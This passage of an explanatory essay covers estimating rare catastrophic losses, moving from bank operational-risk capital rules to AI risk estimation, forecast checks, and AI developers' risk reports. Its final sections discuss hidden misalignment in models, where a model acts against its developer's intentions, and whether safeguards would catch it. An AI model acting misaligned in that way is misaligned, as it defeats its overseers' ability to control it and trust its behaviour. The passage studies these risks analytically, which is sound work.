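
Regulators were partly to blame. The Committee had deliberately let banks choose their methods and expected practice to converge, but it never explained how supervisors should compare the results if that did not happen. US regulators also gave conflicting guidance. They required AMA models to rely heavily on past losses, but in 2015 the Federal Reserve discouraged banks from relying on distributions fitted to historical data in their stress tests and told them to use scenarios.

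The 2016 replacement uses a formula instead of a model. It starts with a measure of the bank's business, built mainly from its interest, fees and trading results, and charges 11% of the first €1 billion, rising to 29% of anything above €30 billion. Call the result B. For banks above €1 billion, the formula then adjusts B for past losses. L is seven times the bank's average yearly losses over ten years, with extra weight for losses above €10 million and still more for those above €100 million. In millions of euros,

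capital = 110 + (B − 110) × ln(e − 1 + L/B).

For a bank with €8 billion of business, B is €1.36 billion. If L is the same, the logarithm is 1 and the capital is also €1.36 billion. Doubling the bank's losses would raise its capital by only 29%, and ten years without any losses would lower it by only 42%.

Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, object that this formula barely responds to risk. They compare two banks with the same amount of business and the same average yearly losses. One has only small losses and the other has only losses above €100 million, so it is far more likely to have a catastrophic year. The formula requires at most 50% more capital for the second bank than for the first, while a model of the AMA type could require more than 30 times as much.

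A thirtyfold difference between two real banks is useful only if the models can measure it. The US bank's data were consistent with capital figures that differed by a factor of ten, so a large part of that difference might be noise.

Mignola and colleagues tried to answer this with a simulation, in which the formula's results usually varied more than those of a simple model. But they drew the losses from a lognormal distribution and then fitted a lognormal distribution to them, so the simulation left out the problem that troubled real banks most, which was choosing a distribution. They also showed, more convincingly, that the formula's capital covered anything from about 99% of years to more than 99.9999%, depending on the bank, so it did not provide a consistent level of safety. They worked for Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, and their figures apply to the 2016 formula, not the revised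 one.

The replacement can also count losses long after the misconduct that caused them. Under the Committee's final standard, losses count for ten years after the bank incurs them. According to *Op risk past is prologue for UK banks*, this would have kept US fines on HSBC, RBS and Barclays in their calculations until 2028, two decades after the misconduct.

*Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks planned to keep using their AMA models for Pillar 2, the process in which supervisors review whether a bank needs more capital than the standard minimum. A model that is too unstable to set the minimum by itself can still help there, because supervisors can question its assumptions and compare it with other evidence.

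### The rules in late 2026

The United States has still not completed the change. In 2023 regulators proposed a standardised charge that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, called "asinine". They tried again in March 2026 with a proposal to remove internal models for both credit and operational risk (RegAlert, *Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026). The largest banks currently calculate two capital ratios, one standardised and one based on their own models. The proposal would replace these with a single ratio (National Mortgage News, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*). It would also lower the charge for activities with a history of low operational risk, such as investment management (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026).

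Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote on the Basel bank capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

In January 2025 the European Union replaced the AMA, which required four kinds of evidence about losses, with a standardised method. The UK has scheduled the same change for January 2027. Both chose an option in the Basel standard that leaves past losses out of the formula, so the minimum charge depends only on the amount of business a bank does.

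### Which failures would recur with AI

The mathematical failures are the easiest to avoid. An AI analyst can model shared causes, try several distributions, and avoid adding a once-in-250-years scenario to a three-year record. A prior can also make the tail estimate less sensitive to a single loss. If the invented bank had used a prior on the small category's tail index, centred on 1.5 and given the same weight as 50 recorded losses, the $1 billion loss would have raised the thousand-year loss from about $93 million to $202 million, a factor of 2.2 instead of 84. But if that loss was a sign of a heavier tail, the prior would have hidden most of that evidence. The choice of prior would also largely determine how much capital the bank had to hold.

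Better formulas can't make up for the missing data. Banks had millions of recorded losses and still could not estimate the far tail reliably, while the invented AI record has one loss. AI records would also share the banks' trouble with categories, since deciding whether AI materially caused a loss can change the count from one to zero. AI systems also change faster than banks do, so developers will often be able to argue, sometimes correctly, that they have already fixed the cause of an old loss.

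A developer has little to gain from understating an estimate that affects nothing, but if a high estimate delays a product or raises an insurance premium, the developer will have the same reason as a bank to prefer a low one. And if regulators respond as those in the US did, by letting new scenarios raise the estimate but never lower it, developers will have a reason not to look for new dangers.

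Supervisors would probably find AI estimates hard to compare too. California's SB 53 largely leaves the method to developers, much as Basel II left it to banks. In the invented example, two developers with the same record could differ only in the tail index they assume, and one could estimate that a loss above $10 billion happens once in 58 years while the other estimates once in 2,300 years.

Ames and colleagues suggested that regulators set the shape of the tail for all banks and let each bank estimate the rest. An AI regulator could do the same. With a tail index of 1 for everyone, both developers would report a rate of once in 233 years, and any remaining differences would come from how often they expect losses above $100 million. But any mistake by the regulator would affect every developer's estimate. If the true index were 0.7, every estimated rate would be about four times too low,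 and the developers' close agreement would make the error harder to notice.

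## Testing the estimate and reporting it

Counting losses above $10 billion would be the best test of an estimate, but it could take centuries. Analysts can run several weaker checks right away.

### Simulating from the prior

An analyst can test the priors before using any data. The analyst draws a frequency and a tail index from them, simulates the losses that would follow, and repeats this thousands of times. Experts then judge whether the simulated losses are credible.

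In the invented example, the prior for the rate of losses above $100 million has a mean of 0.5 a year. Suppose the analyst is choosing between two gamma priors for the tail index, both with a mean of 1. With a and b both equal to 10, the simulations produce a loss above $100 trillion, close to a year of the world's output, about once in 12,000 years. With a and b both equal to 2, which may look like the less restrictive choice, they produce one about every 125 years. Few people would defend the second figure, but they couldn't see it from the prior's mean. The same check would have exposed the problem with the 1979 prior for core melts, which put 5% of its probability on rates below one melt in 13 trillion reactor-years.

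The check can't detect a prior that is believable but wrong. It can also make a good prior worse, because people often find a disaster incredible until they have seen one. In 2007, many bank managers would probably have rejected a simulated year with a $7 billion rogue-trading loss, and Société Générale revealed a loss of that size the following January. An analyst who changes a prior after this check should also publish the results obtained with the original prior.

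### Leaving out one item at a time

The next check is to repeat the calculation without each incident, each expert and each external source in turn.

Suppose the one recorded loss was $2 billion, and the analyst uses the narrower of the two priors for the tail index. The estimated rate of losses above $10 billion is then 0.015 a year, or once in 66 years. Without the incident, it is 0.0065 a year, or once in 155 years. Including the incident raises both the estimated frequency of losses and the estimated share of them that exceed $10 billion.

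The choice of experts can affect the estimate even more. Suppose five experts give tail indices of 0.7, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, and the analyst averages the shares they imply. With 0.43 losses above $100 million a year, the estimate is one loss above $10 billion every 217 years. Leaving out the most pessimistic expert, who said 0.7, changes this to one every 670 years or so, while leaving out any of the others changes the rate by less than a quarter. The pessimist may be right, but their reasons deserve the most scrutiny because the estimate depends so heavily on their answer.

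Removing one external source can change the credibility weight more than the estimate. Suppose the prior comes from five technologies with 4 exposure-years each, which had 0, 1, 2, 2 and 5 losses above $100 million. Partial pooling then gives the AI record a weight of 0.36, and the posterior mean is 0.44 losses a year. If the technology with five losses is removed, the other four differ by less than chance alone would produce. The calculation therefore treats all the sources as having the same underlying rate, so the AI record's weight falls to zero and the estimate is the average of the four technologies, 0.31 a year.

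Removing one item can't expose a mistake that the remaining items share. If all five experts relied on the same flawed paper, the estimate would look stable whichever expert the analyst removed. It helps to remove whole groups as well, such as every expert from one company or every incident from one database. Neither method can reveal an incident that nobody recorded.

### Predicting large losses from smaller ones

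An analyst can also fit the severity distribution to smaller losses and see how well it predicts larger ones. Suppose a database has 200 losses above $1 million, of which 20 exceed $10 million. This implies a tail index of 1, so about 2 losses should exceed $100 million. If the database had 8 that large, the analyst would have to reconsider the distribution, since the chance of at least that many would be about 1 in 2,400. The mismatch could also arise because the database misses many small losses.

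A successful prediction is much less informative than a failed one. The probability that exactly two losses exceed $100 million is 29% if the tail index above $10 million is 1, 14% if it is 0.7 and 11% if it is 1.5, so an analyst who observes two can't rule out any of the three. The analyst also can't use this check to detect a mechanism that causes few losses of $100 million but many of the losses above $10 billion.

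### Recording forecasts for later

The invented scenario in which criminals corrupt an accounting update implies two successful break-ins a year at companies of this kind, a corrupted update every 2.5 years, a widely installed one every 25 years and a $10 billion loss every 250 years. An analyst who writes these figures down now can check the first within a year or two and the second within a decade. If ten years pass without a corrupted update, the estimate was probably too high, because a rate of one every 2.5 years gives only a 2% chance of that happening. The last two steps, which make the disaster 100 times rarer than a corrupted update, will take much longer to test.

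These forecasts need exact definitions and deadlines. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider forecasts of AI milestones useful but warn that a question can be easy to score and still be uninformative. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. Success at forecasting milestones is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting disasters, since the two were almost unrelated among the 2022 forecasters.

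### Applying a decision threshold

Whether an error matters depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator will accept losses above $10 billion at a frequency of at most 0.01 a year (an invented threshold). With a tail index of 0.7, all three estimates of the frequency of losses above $100 million put the frequency of losses above $10 billion over this limit, the lowest at 0.017 a year. With an index of 1.0 or 1.5, all three put it under the limit, the highest at 0.0087. For an analyst who has settled on any of these indices, further work on frequency would therefore not change the decision.

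Frequency would change the result only if the index were between about 0.82 and 0.97, because all three estimates pass above that range and fail below it.

An analyst who averages over several tail indices can have the same problem. If indices of 0.7 and 1.5 are equally plausible, the average is 0.0088 a year with the lowest frequency estimate, which passes, and 0.015 with the middle one, which fails. The regulator must also specify whether the threshold applies to the mean or to a more cautious figure. With a tail index of 1, the mean of 0.0043 passes easily, but the upper end of the 95% range for frequency gives 0.0103, which just fails.

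Touzet and colleagues describe one way to organise this, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with thresholds they have set in advance. The thresholds need to come first because a developer that already knows its estimate will be tempted to argue for a threshold just above it. Touzet and colleagues also found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed safety requirements. An AI regulator could set a fixed requirement that doesn't depend on an estimated tail index, such as forbidding any agent from sending an update to thousands of companies without human approval.

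### Nuclear power as a long-run check

Nuclear power is one of the few technologies for which people predicted the rate of disasters and later had enough operating experience to test the prediction. The US government's 1970s estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years implies 0.7 meltdowns worldwide by 2011. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted ten, so the estimate was too low by a factor of 14. The insurers' estimate of one serious incident in 400 reactor-years implies 36 by the same date, which is too high by a factor of 3.6 if we apply it to meltdowns.

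However, the government study was about American light-water reactors, and the ten meltdowns include Chernobyl and several early reactors with very different designs. Only Three Mile Island and Fukushima involved commercial light-water plants of Western design. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least two such accidents was up to 16%, so they don't rule out the prediction. If we count Fukushima's three melted cores separately, the total is four, and the chance of at least that many falls below 1%. But that calculation assumes the accidents were independent, and a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns.

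Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, counted accidents by cost instead. They estimated that accidents costing more than $20 million had happened about 0.003 times per reactor-year since Chernobyl. This is 60 times the government's predicted rate of core melts, but the two figures are not comparable, because most of these accidents involved no melting. They also argued that the official seven-level scale of nuclear accidents greatly understates the worst ones, and that Chernobyl and Fukushima would need a level of 10 or 11 to match their costs. The scale was never meant to measure cost, so some of this disagreement is about what makes an accident severe.

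Their finding about the tail of nuclear accident costs is more relevant to AI. After Three Mile Island, the typical accident became cheaper, but the costs had a tail index of only 0.5 to 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined. If AI losses had an index of 0.55, the lowest frequency estimate in the invented example would imply a loss above $10 billion every 29 years on average. Nuclear accidents are a poor guide to the size of AI losses, but an index of 0.7 is not an absurd worst case.

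### The case against numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster could justify such an estimate with past cases, but would need a reference class, a set of similar events to count. Car insurers have one, but human extinction from AI resembles no past event. A reliable theory could also justify the estimate. Scientists can use thousands of small asteroid impacts and the physics of collisions to estimate the risk from impacts larger than any observed. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

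This objection is weaker for a $10 billion loss than for extinction. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost the US economy more than that, so such losses have at least a loose reference class. But the comparison with asteroids also counts against the Pareto distribution in the invented example, because it extrapolates from $100 million to $10 billion without any physics to support it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts. That score also gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0%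 if the event happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to round up.

The hundred million is so large because the two forecasters disagree about only 1% of the events. Questions about rare events alone would be a much better test. Suppose 1,000 independent events each have a true probability of 0.1%. The chance that three or fewer happen is 98%, but it would be only 1% if the second forecaster's estimate of 1% per event were right. An exaggeration of this kind is therefore detectable in principle, but it is hard to find a thousand independent events that are similar enough to AI disasters.

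They also object on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability should be able to justify that probability to those people. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied that the risk could also be high, so policies should do good in that case too. This seems right, because we can't confidently call a risk negligible if nobody can estimate it.

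Touzet and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to compare risks and to find the steps where a safeguard would help most, and that analysts can check them against later data. They don't claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones, and they warn that people give precise figures too much weight. An insurer that refused to estimate the risk would still be assuming some level of risk when it set a price, but the assumption would be hidden.

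Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests supplementing probability with two other numbers, Belief and Plausibility. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three sides, the probability of rolling a star might be 1/3. Belief, the share of the evidence that supports a star, is 1/6, because we know of one star among six sides. Plausibility, the share that evidence has not ruled out, is 4/6, because all three unseen sides could also have stars. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures our ignorance.

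Two experts who both give a 25% probability of catastrophe can have very different amounts of evidence. One may have strong evidence, a quarter of it for a catastrophe and three-quarters against. The other may have almost none, with a Belief of 0.1%, evidence against of 0.3% and ignorance of 99.6%. The second expert's 25% is fragile, since it would rise to 50% if the evidence against fell from 0.3% to 0.1%. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is.

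These questions take little effort to ask and would help analysts interpret the answers. Using the answers in a calculation is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce strange and varied results, and that analysts have had less practice with them than with probability. Where ignorance is large, a regulator using a 1-in-100 threshold would approve almost everything if it applied to Belief and almost nothing if it applied to Plausibility.

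### A range, a bound or no figure

An analyst should report a range when defensible assumptions give different results. In the invented example, this means reporting 0.0004 to 0.035 a year and explaining that most of the spread comes from the tail index. A single average would hide that the range includes the threshold. The range spans a factor of 80, just narrow enough that the rule of Mengesha and colleagues doesn't call for abstaining.

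A bound is more suitable when the analyst can defend only one end of the range. It is useful if it settles the decision. An upper limit below 1 in 100 would show that the risk is acceptable, and a lower limit above 1 in 100 would show that the risk isn't. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 a year, which doesn't settle the decision because the true rate could still be above or below 1 in 100.

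For some quantities, such as an average yearly loss that depends mainly on an arbitrary cap, the analyst should not give a figure. The analyst should instead say what evidence is missing, so that readers don't assume the risk is zero.

Every figure also needs a date and a description of the safeguards it assumes. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI developers work on control as part of making a usable product, whereas an asteroid's path is the same whether or not we plan to deflect it. AI therefore has no obvious "risk without safeguards" to estimate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that the risk of losing control of AI is hard to bound even for the next few months, because AI systems might suddenly speed up their own development.

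### What developers publish

AI developers mostly describe their risks in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls some kinds of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and says the resulting harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions or in clearly objectionable ways. In April, Anthropic had rated the overall risk from its Claude Mythos Preview model as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026).

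The blogger Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report bases its verbal rating on a formula. It divides misalignment into types and, for each type, multiplies the probability that it occurs by the expected harm and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The report's arguments lead to a rating of "very low", which Anthropic raised to "low" to allow for uncertainty.

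Without numbers, readers can't tell how large such a product is. If "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that safeguards prevent 55% to 75% of the harm, the first and last factors multiply to between 0.25% and 4.5%. Mowshowitz also doubts the last factor, arguing that if a model were misaligned in most situations and nobody had noticed, the safeguards would probably have failed too. If they prevented only a tenth of the harm, the product would be 0.9% to 9%.

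He has a similar objection to the report's list of eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic designed its safeguards with those eight in mind, so their success against them is weak evidence that they would work against a ninth. It would be more convincing to test the safeguards on dangers their designers had not considered, just as an analyst tests a severity distribution on losses that were not used to fit it.

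METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the rating could become outdated as soon as the models improve. Their review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

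Reviewers can also agree with a rating but dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research was low. But METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether its model could automate research for an earlier report, from February. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of the workforce could disagree.

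Cotra, who works with METR, thinks companies' claims about risk are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Numbers alone would not be enough, because people interpret them differently too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. A compromise is to attach a range of probabilities to each verbal rating, much as the UK's National Risk Register sorts threats into bands of likelihood and impact.

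The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers who sign it to model systemic risks and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimates can be in words or numbers. A developer in the invented example could therefore report either that a $10 billion loss is "unlikely" or that it would happen between 0.0004 and 0.035 times a year, depending on the tail index. Only the second answer would show a regulator that the risk might exceed a threshold of 1 in 100.
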